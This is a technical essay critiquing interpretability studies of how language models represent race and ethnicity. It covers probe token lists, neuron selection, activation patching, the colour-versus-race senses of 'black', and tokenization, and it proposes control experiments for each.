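The F1 score for a group combines recall, the share of the group's texts that the probe labels correctly, with precision, the share of the texts given that group's label that belong to it. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all groups, so small groups count as much as large ones. If 90 of 100 patients were White, 8 Black and 2 Asian, a probe that labelled every patient White would be 90% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.32. Mistral's probe has an accuracy of 90.66% but a macro-F1 of 0.70, which suggests that it does considerably worse on at least one of the smaller groups.

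### Comparing the main tables with the full lists

In their main text, Hu and colleagues list a few tokens for each direction and conclude that, in all three models, the tokens "align closely with the target race/ethnicity categories". The full lists in the appendix match those categories much less consistently.

Some full lists do support the conclusion. For Llama's "Black" direction from direct mentions, all twenty tokens are forms of "black", "African" or "negro", including the Chinese 黑 and the Dutch "zwarte". About half of Mistral's "Latino" list from ToxiGen relates to Latin America, including "Salvador", "Colombia" and "Santiago".

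The ToxiGen table in the main text omits two of the fifteen directions, Qwen's "Black" and "Middle Eastern". No token on either direction's full list is visibly related to the group. Besides the code fragments described earlier, the "Black" list includes the Russian word for "either" and a Chinese phrase meaning "didn't expect". The "Middle Eastern" list includes "/xhtml", ".clearRect" and "lambda".

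Printing only part of a token list can also make weak evidence look strong. For Llama's "Latino" direction, the main table shows "Mundo", the Spanish word for "world", and "_BORDER", which rank twelfth and fourteenth on the full list, after tokens such as "ucwords", "Buchanan" and "aside". A reader who sees "_BORDER" next to "Mundo" may take it as a reference to migration from Mexico. But the underscore and capitals are typical of names in computer code, where a border is usually the edge of a window or table. The rest of the list has nothing to do with migration.

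The directions for White patients from direct mentions are the hardest to read, even though they come from probes that were right more than 90% of the time. The main table leaves this cell blank for Llama and Mistral, and gives only one token for Qwen, the Chinese character for "white". Llama's full list contains "Wake", "Bread", "Josh", "Jackets", "Marina" and the Portuguese word for "neighbourhood". Mistral's consists mostly of word fragments such as "ogle", "heid" and "zym".

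Sorting a full list of tokens by hand gives a better summary than choosing a few. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) did a simple version of this for directions related to risky and safe behaviour, counting how many of the top ten tokens at each layer were relevant. For a demographic direction, the count should separate the four possible contents from the first section: the group, another sense of its name, a proxy or stereotype, and unrelated tokens. The next table does this for Mistral's two "Black" directions, one from ToxiGen and one from direct clinical mentions. Many tokens fit more than one of these contents, so the table has separate rows for them.

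| Content | ToxiGen | Share | Direct mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | none | 0% | "blacks", "Negro" | 10% |
| Group or another sense | "black" (twice), "Black" (twice), "white" | 25% | "black", "Black", "AA" | 15% |
| Group or continent | "African" | 5% | "African", "Afr", "Af" (twice) | 20% |
| Proxy or stereotype | none | 0% | "Africa", "Niger", "Nigeria", "Jama", "slavery", "slave" | 30% |
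| Unrelated | "/******", "corpor", "Coff", "Email", "email", "uh", "publicly", "spell", "ta", "Palm", "Parl", "riel", "mask", "rele" | 70% | "ament", "sist", "external" (twice), "lando" | 25% |

In the full token list for the ToxiGen direction, 70% of the tokens are unrelated and none refers unmistakably to the group, although the main table's row, "black, African, Black", looks like a clear label. The direction from clinical notes is easier to defend, but the largest group of its tokens is African and Caribbean places and references to slavery. Neither list has a token that can only mean the colour, such as "darken", so this count doesn't show how much the colour sense contributes.

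Such counts depend on who does the sorting. Someone who expects Llama's "White" list to make sense could count "Josh" as a typical name, "ycz" as part of a Polish surname and "Bread" as a reference to "white bread". That would explain five of the twenty tokens, because "Josh" and "Bread" each appear twice in different forms, but a stricter reader would accept none. Having two people sort the list independently, without knowing its label, would show how much of the interpretation comes from the expectation.

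### Why an accurate probe can have an unreadable list

Nadaf shows that a direction can work well without favouring relevant tokens. Nadaf computed directions for twelve simple tasks, such as forming a past tense, by subtracting average activations on plain prompts from those on prompts with worked examples. When these directions were added to the activations of six models, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time on some tasks. But the fifty tokens these directions favoured most included fragments such as "deo" and "aday", and on average at most 3.5% of the fifty were correct answers. Nadaf concludes that these directions encode an instruction for later layers to carry out, not the answer itself.

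By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a measure based on vocabulary reading closely predicted which concepts researchers could steer in five models, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The paper explains that a steering direction must give a high score to the target token. The results are probably compatible, because a direction that works by making certain words more likely should have a readable list of tokens, while one that starts a longer computation need not.

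Nadaf's explanation does not apply to the unreadable lists from Hu and colleagues. The directions in Nadaf's study worked best in early layers, where many later layers could still act on them. Hu and colleagues trained their probes on the final layer, after which only the normalization and the output matrix remain. Something else must therefore explain how the probes can be accurate while some of their columns favour unrelated tokens. There are several hypotheses, but nobody has tested them on these directions.

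One possible explanation is that the probe weights contain corrections for other sources of variation, as the previous section explained. That section also suggested a vector shared by all columns, but this seems less likely to be the main cause for Qwen. A large shared vector should bring the same tokens to the top for several groups, and Qwen's "Black", "Latino" and "Middle Eastern" lists have no token in common.

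The White directions may instead represent an absence. If the columns of a three-group probe sum to zero, as they do after centring, then

w_White = −(w_Black + w_Asian).

A token's score for White is then minus the sum of its scores for the other two groups. The probe could recognise White patients by the lack of anything that points to Black or Asian patients. The top of the White list would contain the tokens with the lowest combined scores for those two groups, and these tokens need not have any meaning. If so, words such as "African" and "Asian" should be at the bottom of the White list, which is easy to check. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva routinely read both ends of their lists.

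Class imbalance could have a similar effect. If most of the patients are White, the probe can make White its default answer through the constant b, which doesn't appear in the token list, so w_White contributes less. For a small group, the probe would have too few texts to separate the group from accidents of wording. For Qwen's "Middle Eastern" direction, one column also has to cover statements about Jews, Muslims and people from the Middle East, which may have little in common inside the model.

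Some evidence suggests that the unreadable directions contain relevant information. Hu and colleagues compared each direction with the output vectors of all neurons in the last four layers and took the twenty with the highest cosine similarity. For Qwen's "Black" direction, these included a neuron whose top tokens are "black" and 黑. Qwen's last four layers have about 76,000 neurons, so even if ten of them favoured "black", a random twenty would include one of the ten only about 0.3% of the time. The twenty for Qwen's "Middle Eastern" direction included neurons for Israel, Islam and Judaism, and those for Llama's "White" direction included one for the word "white" in several languages. In each case the direction probably favours the group's name, or another sense of it, too weakly to bring the word into the top twenty tokens. The rank of "black" in Qwen's full vocabulary would show this directly.

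Researchers can also test how much of a direction's accuracy the listed tokens could explain. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva built a second detector from surface features that their lists suggested, such as formal connectives and "polished" vocabulary. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 76–82 on one benchmark and 88–91 on another. The detector that used the directions scored 13–24 points higher on the first and 9–12 points higher on the second, so the lists described much, but not all, of the difference between the texts. An equivalent test for race would classify clinical notes by counting the listed words. It would almost certainly fail with Llama's "White" list, because few notes would probably mention Josh, bread or jackets.

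### Keeping only the neurons that look right

Hu and colleagues took the twenty neurons closest to each direction as candidates and dropped those whose top tokens did not clearly match the group. They described the remaining neurons as evidence that models divide race into facets such as group names, places and religions.

Under this rule, the researchers removed every neuron whose tokens were unrelated to its group, so the related tokens in the results are partly a product of the selection. To judge the finding, a reader needs to know how many candidates failed. On ToxiGen, each model had 100 candidates, twenty for each of five directions, and the full tables list 16 neurons for Qwen and 8 for Mistral. One neuron remained for Qwen's "Black" direction and none for Mistral's "Latino" direction, whose own token list is among the clearest.

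A low pass rate is not necessarily bad, since relevant neurons may be rare, but we don't know what the rate would be for a direction unrelated to race. The last layers contain many neurons for countries, languages and nationalities, so any twenty candidates may include a few that fit a broad category such as "Asian" or "White". A fair comparison would mix the candidates with neurons close to placebo directions and have someone decide what to keep without knowing which group each neuron came from.

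The matches are also looser than they appear in the main tables. One neuron that Hu and colleagues kept for Mistral's "Middle Eastern" group favours "Jewish" and "Jerusalem" but also "JavaScript" and "JSON", which suggests that it tracks spelling as much as meaning. Another, kept for Qwen's "Asian" group, mainly favours words for "habit", because the Chinese character for it is also Xi Jinping's surname.

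Testing whether a neuron responds to texts about its group is a more independent check, because the selection rule used only output tokens. Hu and colleagues measured average activations on ToxiGen texts that the probes had not trained on. The neurons for Latino and Middle Eastern groups responded most clearly to their own group, with averages of 0.83 and 0.90 in Llama, and the neurons for Black people were also selective in all three models. The neurons for Asian and Native American groups were not consistently selective, and in several models their averages for their own group were small or negative. Yet the "Native American" directions have some of the most uniform token lists in the study, which repeat "native" and "Native", so a uniform list does not guarantee that the neurons behind it respond to the group.

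### When a proxy produces the clearest list

The probes that Hu and colleagues trained on indirect mentions show how a dataset can determine what a direction means. Llama's "White" direction from these notes, discussed in the first section, favours "Kremlin" and "Putin", and all twenty tokens on its list concern Russia and its neighbours. The list may be the most coherent in the study, but it fits its label worst. Llama's "White" direction from direct mentions separates patients who are actually described by race, yet its list is close to meaningless.

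This happened because Russian was the most frequent language among the White patients in these notes, so a probe can do well at separating them from Black and Asian patients by detecting references to Russia. The directions for the other groups changed in the same way. In Llama, the "Black" direction favours "Haiti", "Dominican" and "Bahamas", and the "Asian" direction favours "Cambodia" and "Buddhism".

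All three models gave Russian or Eastern European tokens for "White". Because the three probes were trained on the same notes, this agreement mainly shows that each model can represent Russia, and isn't independent evidence that language models associate whiteness with Russia. In a hospital where most White patients with an interpreter spoke Portuguese, the same method would probably give "Lisbon". To test this, a researcher could remove the Russian speakers, or give each language equal weight, and train the probe again. If the direction changes substantially, it probably represented Russia rather than White people.

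The difference between the two kinds of probe is therefore not evidence that a model has separate concepts of race for explicit and implicit cues. Hu and colleagues describe the two as partly overlapping internal pathways. A simpler description is that the probe learned to recognise race words from one set of notes and nationalities from the other, and that the two vocabularies overlap.

### Changing the neurons

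The first section mentioned the experiment in which Hu and colleagues reversed the effect of the neurons they had kept. For each sentence with an indirect mention, the models had to choose from "White", "Black or African American" and "Asian". For the cases that a model got wrong in its most common way, Hu and colleagues changed the activation a of each selected neuron to

a′ = −k·|a|, with k = 5, 10 or 20.

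This makes every selected neuron suppress the tokens it favours, whatever its original sign. The last column of the table shows the results for neurons from direct mentions at k = 5.

| Model | Most common error | Number of cases | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | White patient classed as Asian | 27 of 36 errors | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | White patient classed as Black | 16 of 21 errors | 75% |
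| Llama-3.1-8B | White patient classed as Asian | 395 of 413 errors | about 80% |

Neurons from indirect mentions corrected fewer answers in every model. Larger values of k were no better overall and often made the answers worse. At k = 20, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases, and stronger changes in Mistral increasingly moved its answers to "Asian" instead of "White".

The experiment shows that the neurons can change the answer, which a token list could not show. It is weaker evidence that they represent race or caused the original errors. Many of the neurons from direct mentions favour "Asian" or "Black", the words the model has to write. They are in the last four layers, so making them strongly negative lowers the score of the wrong answer almost directly. This would happen even if a neuron did nothing except promote a word. Hu and colleagues explain the difference between the two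 sets similarly, writing that the direct neurons are more closely tied to producing explicit race labels. The sets also differ in size. For Mistral's "Black" group, the full tables list five neurons from direct mentions and one from indirect mentions.

The activations before the change make the causal explanation harder to accept. In Qwen, the "Asian" neurons from direct mentions were highly active for everyone. Among correctly classified patients, their average activation was 6.04 for White patients and 3.86 for Asian patients, whereas a neuron that detected Asian patients should be more active for Asian patients. The prompt may explain the high activity for everyone, because it always includes "Asian" among the options. In Llama, the equivalent neurons had a negative average (−0.59) when the model wrongly answered "Asian". On average they already counted against that answer, and the intervention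 strengthened this effect, so it could correct the error without removing its cause.

The test also covered only patients whom the models had misclassified. An intervention that stops a model from ever answering "Asian" would remove all of Llama's 395 main errors, but it would also misclassify every Asian patient. Applying the same intervention to patients whom the model had classified correctly would reveal such new errors. Changing an equal number of random neurons from the same layers would show how much of the effect depends on the choice of neurons.

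## Testing which sense of a group word is represented

A token list headed by "black" does not show whether a direction or neuron represents the people, the colour or just the word. To find out, researchers can compare how the model processes the word in contexts that call for different senses. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this for "black" and "white" in Meta's Llama 3 models. They concluded that safety training makes the models treat the words as colours when the context is ambiguous, and that this makes their answers more biased.

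### Bias in word associations

The behavioural part of the study builds on *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which adapts a test from psychology. In the original test, people sort words by pressing keys, and faster responses indicate a stronger association, for example between a group and unpleasant things. The adapted version asks models to write one of two group words after each word in a list. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones.

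Sun and colleagues shortened the list to two words. In an implicit prompt, the model has to assign "black" and "white" to, for example, "walkman" and "grenade", using each once. In the matching explicit prompt, it has to say whether it agrees that one of these pairings is right. Other prompts pair the colours with pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or with words for innocence and guilt. With four variations of each, the set has 9,232 prompts. A model that answered at random would pair "black" with the negative word in 50% of implicit prompts, and a model that rejected every stereotype would score 0% on the explicit ones.

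The researchers compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%.

When the implicit prompts began with an instruction to consider black and white "purely as colors", the aligned model's bias was 93.6%, almost the same as without it. Bias fell to 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white". Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model was treating the two words as colours even without the instruction.

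The result for names is clearly below 50%, so the model gave the negative word to the white-associated name more often than chance. Training against racial stereotypes may have caused this overcorrection. Whatever the cause, the model evidently responds to something about the names that it does not respond to in the words "black" and "white".

### Placing the word in a question about its sense

For more direct evidence, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another. They worked with the smaller Llama 3 8B models and followed these steps:

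1. Ask the model "What does something refer to? Choose one: race or color. Correct answer:" and record the probabilities of "race" and "color". The word "something" is a placeholder, which the researchers chose because it made the two probabilities nearly equal.
2. Run the model on an association prompt and save the activation of "black" or "white" at one layer.
3. Ask the question again, but at layer 2 replace the activation of "something" with the saved one.
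4. Record the two probabilities again, and repeat the procedure with activations from every other layer.

If P_0 is the probability without patching and P_ℓ the probability after inserting an activation from layer ℓ, the average change over L layers is

ΔP_race = (1/L) Σ_ℓ (P_ℓ(race) − P_0(race)),

and likewise for colour. The race-blind score is

r_blind = ΔP_color − ΔP_race.

Here is an example with invented numbers and only two layers.

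| | "race" | "color" |
|---|---|---|
| No patching | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Activation from layer 5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Activation from layer 20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The average change is (0.06 − 0.02)/2 = 0.02 for "race" and (0.26 + 0.10)/2 = 0.18 for "color", so the score is 0.16. Sun and colleagues interpret a positive score as blindness to race, but in this example "race" also became slightly more likely. The score shows only which answer gained more, so a model can have a positive score while still representing race.

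The real scores were as follows.

| Words in the prompt | Aligned, implicit | Aligned, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| The same, with the colour instruction | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

In the aligned model, the colour instruction again made almost no difference to the implicit prompts, while names moved the answer towards "race". The layer-by-layer results for the plain prompts correlated at 0.94 with those for the colour instruction. Their correlation with the results for names, −0.25, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model mainly represents "black" and "white" as colours in ambiguous prompts, whereas the base model represents both senses about equally.

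### What the forced choice hides

The conclusion about the base model is doubtful because its score is close to zero in every condition. A working test should at least distinguish "DeShawn" from a word that the prompt has just described as a colour, but the two scores differ by only 0.016. The base model was not trained to answer questions, so the inserted activation may have had little effect on its answer. Shifts in opposite directions at different layers could also have cancelled out. The patching results therefore don't show that alignment removed a racial sense that the base model had represented.

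The result for names is also less informative than it looks, because "color" is an implausible answer for any name. A negative score might only mean that the model has recognised something other than a colour. Names of cities or companies would be a useful control. If "Boston" also moved the answer towards "race", the score for "DeShawn" would be weak evidence that the model associates that name with race.

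The same problem affects "black" and "white". In an association prompt, the model also has to write these words as labels, and their activations may mainly represent that role. The activations may also represent the words' spelling, or a general sense of darkness and evil. The only answers to the question are "race" and "color", so the model has to choose one of them even if the activations represent something else.

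The correlation of 0.94 could also arise because both sets of prompts contain the words "black" and "white". Anything the model represents about these words regardless of context would make the two sets of results similar. Checking this requires a race-blind score for the same words in a context about race. Sun and colleagues used such a context, "Race: black and white.", in a later experiment, but they give no race-blind score for it. A clearly negative score would show that the test responds to context, while a score near 0.19 would suggest that it responds mainly to the words.

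"Color" could also be the model's usual answer for "black", whatever the inserted activation contains. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) studied a similar method, in which the model explains an activation inserted into a new prompt, and found that familiar word associations sometimes overrode information the activation carried from its original context. A simple check would be to type "black" into the question instead of patching. If the answers are the same, patching has provided no evidence about how the model understood "black" in the association prompt.

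Probabilities can also exaggerate a small difference. If the model's raw score for "color" is 2 points higher than for "race" and no other answer is likely, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. The activation could carry a good deal of the racial sense and still produce that result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared probabilities with differences in raw scores and found that the two measures can give different estimates of how much a token matters. It also argues that probabilities can fail to reveal parts of a model that make an answer less likely.

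Finally, the smaller model does not show the behaviour that the patching is meant to explain. Explicit bias was only 8.1% in the aligned 70B model but 61.1% in the aligned 8B model. Sun and colleagues attribute this to weaker safety training in smaller models, which is plausible. But they hypothesise that representing race triggers the safety training, and the 8B model endorsed stereotypes in most explicit prompts even though its race-blind score was much lower there than in implicit prompts (0.005 against 0.188).

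### Letting the model describe the activation

Sun and colleagues also used SelfIE (Self-Interpretation of Embeddings), which inserts an activation into a prompt that instructs the model to explain it in free text. The descriptions of "black" and "white" were about colour or race, or were meaningless, for instance because they repeated the instruction. GPT-4o first classified the descriptions, and at least two researchers checked each label. The table gives the average number of descriptions related to race.

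| Model | Explicit prompts | Implicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 129.64 | 96.44 |
| Aligned | 51.89 | 24.75 |

The aligned model gave about 74% fewer racial descriptions than the base model on implicit prompts, which fits the claim that alignment weakens the racial sense. But it also gave 60% fewer on explicit prompts. One explanation is that alignment trains models to avoid mentioning race. Because each model described its own activations, this avoidance could reduce racial descriptions even if the activations had not changed.

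Exchanging the activations would help separate the two explanations. If the base model described the aligned model's activations in racial terms, the racial sense would still be there, and the aligned model would just be less likely to include it in its descriptions. The exchange may need a correction for differences between the models' activation spaces. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) learned a mapping between different models' activations, but concluded that the approach needs more work. It found that a model given only the original text could do equally well on some tasks, so a fair test should also include descriptions written from the prompt alone.

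### Injecting the racial sense

In the next experiment, the researchers tried to change which sense of "black" and "white" the model represented. They replaced the activations of these words in the association prompts with their activations from "Race: black and white." This lowered the aligned 8B model's average implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The association of "black" with weapons fell from 90% to 57.5%, with negative adjectives from 100% to 75%, and with guilt from 100% to 82.5%.

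The replacement covered ten consecutive layers at a time and worked best in early layers. At layers 5–14, it reduced all three associations by between 17.5 and 25 percentage points. After layer 18 it had little or no effect, probably because the model had already passed the relevant information on to later tokens. Each result is based on 40 prompts, so the drop in the association with guilt represents seven changed answers.

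The injection shows that the early activations of "black" and "white" causally influence the answer, but it doesn't establish that the racial sense reduced the bias. The new activations come from a short phrase with no list of words and no instruction to choose, so they may just disrupt the task. Disruption would push the answers towards 50%, and all three associations moved in that direction.

A control with activations from "Color: black and white." would distinguish these explanations, but Sun and colleagues do not report one. If this control left the bias near 97%, the racial sense would likely have caused the reduction. If it also lowered the bias to about 71%, disruption would be the more likely cause. A neutral phrase such as "Words: black and white." would provide a second comparison.

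Sun and colleagues also trained the model on 431 examples of ambiguous sentences about black and white answered with statements about race. Training only the early layers reduced implicit bias to 42.3%, compared with 58.7% for the late layers. Disruption alone should not push bias below 50%, so the early-layer result is better evidence for their hypothesis. But the training answers also described discrimination, for example that Black and white employees experience workplace policies differently. The model may have learned to bring up unfair treatment whenever it sees the two words, which is a larger change than switching senses.

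### Colour symbolism or racial stereotype

If the aligned model represents "black" as a colour, its association of the word with weapons may also be about the colour. English links black with evil and white with innocence, as in "blackmail" and "white knight". A model could learn to pair "black" with "guilty" from such language without drawing on any belief about Black people.

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker intended. They also acknowledge that language models link the colour black to negative concepts. Their definition makes sense for judging harm, because a user who sees "black" next to "grenade" may well take it as a statement about people. But it does not help determine what an activation represents, because a direction computed from these prompts could consist largely of colour symbolism.

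Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. Kareklas, Brunel and Coulter (2013), in *Judgment is not color blind*, used black and white shapes to measure colour preferences and photographs of faces to measure racial preferences. The participants were 245 white and 81 Black students in the United States. Positive scores in the table indicate a preference for white shapes or white faces.

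| Participants | Shapes | Faces | Faces, after removing the colour preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Black | 0.36 | −0.02 | −0.21 |

Both groups preferred white shapes, and people with a stronger colour preference also tended to prefer white faces more. After adjusting for colour preference, Kareklas and colleagues found that each group preferred faces of its own race. The averages are consistent with subtracting about 0.52 times the colour score from the face score, and a different multiplier would change the size of the remaining preference. The design is useful for studying language models because neither measurement used the words "black" and "white" to mean both colour and race.

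Evidence from models also suggests that both colour and race contribute to bias. Bai and colleagues tested eight models and found the strongest racial associations with the words "black" and "dark". Bias was weaker but still present with African and Arab names, and absent with Asian and Hispanic ones. The difference between "black" and African names could come partly from colour, although safety training may also have a stronger effect on responses to names. But colour can't explain why GPT-4 tended to recommend applicants with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for lower-status jobs.

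A gap between explicit and implicit bias can also arise without an ambiguous word. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) ran the association test on seven models with the words "transgender" and "cisgender", which have no colour sense. The models showed no bias when asked directly, yet they mostly paired negative words with "transgender". Safety training can therefore leave implicit associations in place even when the group word has no other sense.

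Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, compared models that answered directly with models that first wrote out their reasoning. With reasoning, average bias fell from 0.49 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The association between race and guilt weakened the most, while the one based on words for skin tone, such as "dark" and "light", hardly changed. Apsel and Jones suggest that "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people, whereas "Black" next to words about guilt has few other interpretations. In a second experiment, reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative associations of the word "cause".

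These results suggest that models can recognise the guilt test as racial when they reason about it. The results don't show which sense the models represented when they answered directly, because the reasoning may have introduced the racial interpretation. The effect also varied by model, with bias falling from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude but staying at 0.46 in Llama, the family that Sun and colleagues studied.

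Better-chosen test words could separate colour symbolism from racial stereotypes. "Guilt" fits both, whereas "coal" and "midnight" fit only the colour, and "jazz" and "basketball" fit only associations with the group. If "black" in an ambiguous prompt is associated with "coal" but not "jazz", the colour sense is probably dominant. Researchers could also replace "black" and "white" with "charcoal" and "ivory". If "charcoal" were as strongly associated with weapons as "black" is, that would show that colour is enough to produce the effect.

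A test for a racial association could use "African American" and "European American" in the base model, where safety training cannot suppress the answer. If the base model showed no bias with these terms, race would be a less likely explanation for its 64.1% bias with "black" and "white".

### Neurons that mix senses of one word

The same problem affects other words, such as "black". Hu and colleagues labelled some neurons with racial groups, and four of their "Black" neurons have quite different token lists, although "black" appears in all of them.

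| Neuron | Tokens that suggest people | Tokens that suggest colour or darkness | Other words and fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3868 | "blacks", "Blacks" | none | "blacklist", "Blackburn", "blackout", ".lack" |
| Llama, 13826 | "African", "Afro", "negro", "blacks" | none | "af", "frica" |
| Qwen, 18261 | "blacks" | "dark", "darken", 黑暗 (darkness) | "den" |
| Mistral, 12572 | "African", "Negro", "blacks" | "dark" | "BL", "blk" |

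Neuron 13826 is the best candidate for the group, though its list would also fit the continent. Neuron 18261 seems to represent the colour and darkness, and Mistral's neuron combines the two senses. For neuron 3868, the fragment ".lack" suggests that spelling has some influence, because it shares letters with "black" but has no related meaning. Averaging neurons like these would mix responses to people, darkness and spelling under a single label.

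"Native" has at least as many senses. One Qwen neuron labelled "Native American" favours "native" and "indigenous", but also "natural", "naturally" and the Chinese words 自然 and 天然, which both mean natural. The Chinese words share no letters with "native", so the neuron seems to represent a broader idea of things being natural or original to a place. Another Qwen neuron with the same label favours "hometown", "homeland" and "birth", which fits the sense in "native country". Neither list contains a token that refers only to Native Americans.

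A Llama neuron in this group favours "native" together with "energy", "supply" and 能源 (Chinese for "energy"). No sense of "native" means energy, so this mixture probably comes from the model, as with the neuron for "Kenya" and "context" in the first section. Sentences that separate the senses of "native" would not explain the response to "energy", which needs its own test.

Qwen's "Asian" neuron for "habit", mentioned in the previous section, mixes two uses of the Chinese character 习, which can mean "habit" and is also Xi Jinping's surname. The neuron favours English words such as "habit" and "accustomed", so it is not limited to the character itself. It also favours Xi's full name and his title, General Secretary, which are unrelated to habits.

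The label "Asian" fits only if the neuron also responds to texts about Asian people that mention neither habits nor Xi. If it responds only to those two topics, it probably tracks the character 习, which appears in Chinese words for habits and is also Xi's surname, and its connection with Asia comes from that one politician's name.

### A procedure for other group words

Researchers can test which sense of a group word a model represents by comparing sentences that use the word in different senses. Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) built a dataset for this kind of comparison in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*. It contrasts sentences such as "Black people are friendly" with "The black dress is elegant", and for words like "Japanese", it contrasts the nationality with the language.

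Zhou and colleagues measured whether models preferred the sentences with unpleasant attributes, on a scale from −50 to 50. The smaller version of BERT, an early language model, scored 10.2 for the racial sense of "black" and −6.6 for the colour. The larger version scored −17.6 and −8.9. The score for the racial sense changed sign between the two versions, so results for one model may not hold for another. The sentences about "black" also came from only four templates, with five pleasant and five unpleasant words.

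These sentences need changing before researchers can use them with models like Llama. In BERT, a token's activation depends on the words on both sides of it, but in Llama it depends only on the token and the words before it. The activation of "black" in "The black dress" is therefore unaffected by "dress", and the activation of "Black" in "Black people" is unaffected by "people". Any difference between the two would come from the capital letter and the word "The". The context that determines the sense has to come before the group word, as in the following examples.

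| Word | Group sense | Other sense | Neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | Asked about the man's race, she said black | Asked about the car's colour, she said black | The next word on the list is black |
| Japanese | Asked about his nationality, she said Japanese | Asked about the film's language, she said Japanese | The next word on the list is Japanese |
| native | Asked if the villagers were settlers or indigenous, she said native | Asked if the app ran in a browser, she said native | The next word on the list is native |

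A real test needs many sentences of each kind, with different topics and wording. Each sentence should have a second version with a contrasting word, such as "white" in place of "black". The researcher projects the activation of the last word in each version onto the direction, then subtracts the result for "white" from the one for "black". This removes most of the effect of words that both versions share, such as "race" and "car". The neutral sentences show how much of the difference comes from the words themselves, since their context doesn't favor either sense.

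Comparing names avoids the ambiguous word. The researcher puts Black-associated and white-associated names in the same sentences, then subtracts the average projection of the white-associated names from that of the Black-associated names. The table uses invented numbers to show the patterns to expect from three directions.

| What the direction represents | Race sentences | Colour sentences | Neutral sentences | Names |
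|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| The colour | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| The word itself | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Race sentences alone cannot distinguish the first direction from the third, and names alone cannot distinguish the second from the third. If a direction mixes these, reporting all four numbers is more informative than giving it a single label. Placebo directions show how large the differences can be by chance. The test should also cover several layers, since early activations may not yet reflect the context.

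The same sentences can test a question like "race or color" before it is applied to ambiguous prompts. The answer should be "race" for the race sentences and "color" for the color sentences, whichever option comes first. The question should also include an option such as "neither". The neutral sentences show which answer the model gives by default. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) takes a related precaution with open-ended descriptions. Its method proposes possible concepts, then scores each one by how well it matches the original activation, so a description isn't chosen just because the model is likely to write it.

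Personal names are more useful for some groups than for others. Few first names identify someone as Native American, so a test of "native" could instead use the names of peoples, such as "Navajo" and "Cherokee". The test would need to check these names for other senses too, since "Cherokee" is also the name of a Jeep model.

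## Checking for shared word pieces and unequal names

A tokenizer may split the name of a people, such as "Navajo", into several tokens. The name then has several activations at every layer, and some of its pieces also occur in unrelated words. A direction computed from such names can reflect the pieces, or just how many there are.

### How tokenizers split words and models rebuild them

Many language models use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, adding each joined pair to the vocabulary until it is large enough. Frequent words therefore become single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. The pieces need not be meaningful. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness" split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Several sequences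 of tokens can usually spell the same word, but the tokenizer normally uses only one. In an example from *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025), it always splits "sampler" into "sam" and "pler", although "s", "ample" and "r" would also spell it.

Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama2-7B combines the pieces of a word at its last token. They collected 10,000 words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, while keeping typical word endings last. A classifier that compared the last token's activation with known examples distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. Accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last token.

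In another test, Kaplan and colleagues artificially split words that are normally one token, such as "cats" (into "ca" and "ts"). In more than 80% of cases, the last piece's activation at layer 15 was closer to the original word's input vector than to any other word's. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no input vector of their own, so the researchers inserted the last token's activation into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. With activations from layers 5–7, the model wrote the right word 64% of the time. For about 23% of the words, it failed with activations from every layer. The model may represent some of these words in a form that the prompt cannot use, but researchers shouldn't assume that it has a whole-word representation of every rare name.

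Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in the same model with pairs of artificially split words. The model rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but does badly with "err" and "or". Both pairs end in the same piece, so information about the first piece must reach it through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at the last piece from successful runs into failed ones. At the second layer, which they number Layer 1, this closed 53% of the gap in how well the model rebuilt the word from the successful run. They also tested pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap for these pairs, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

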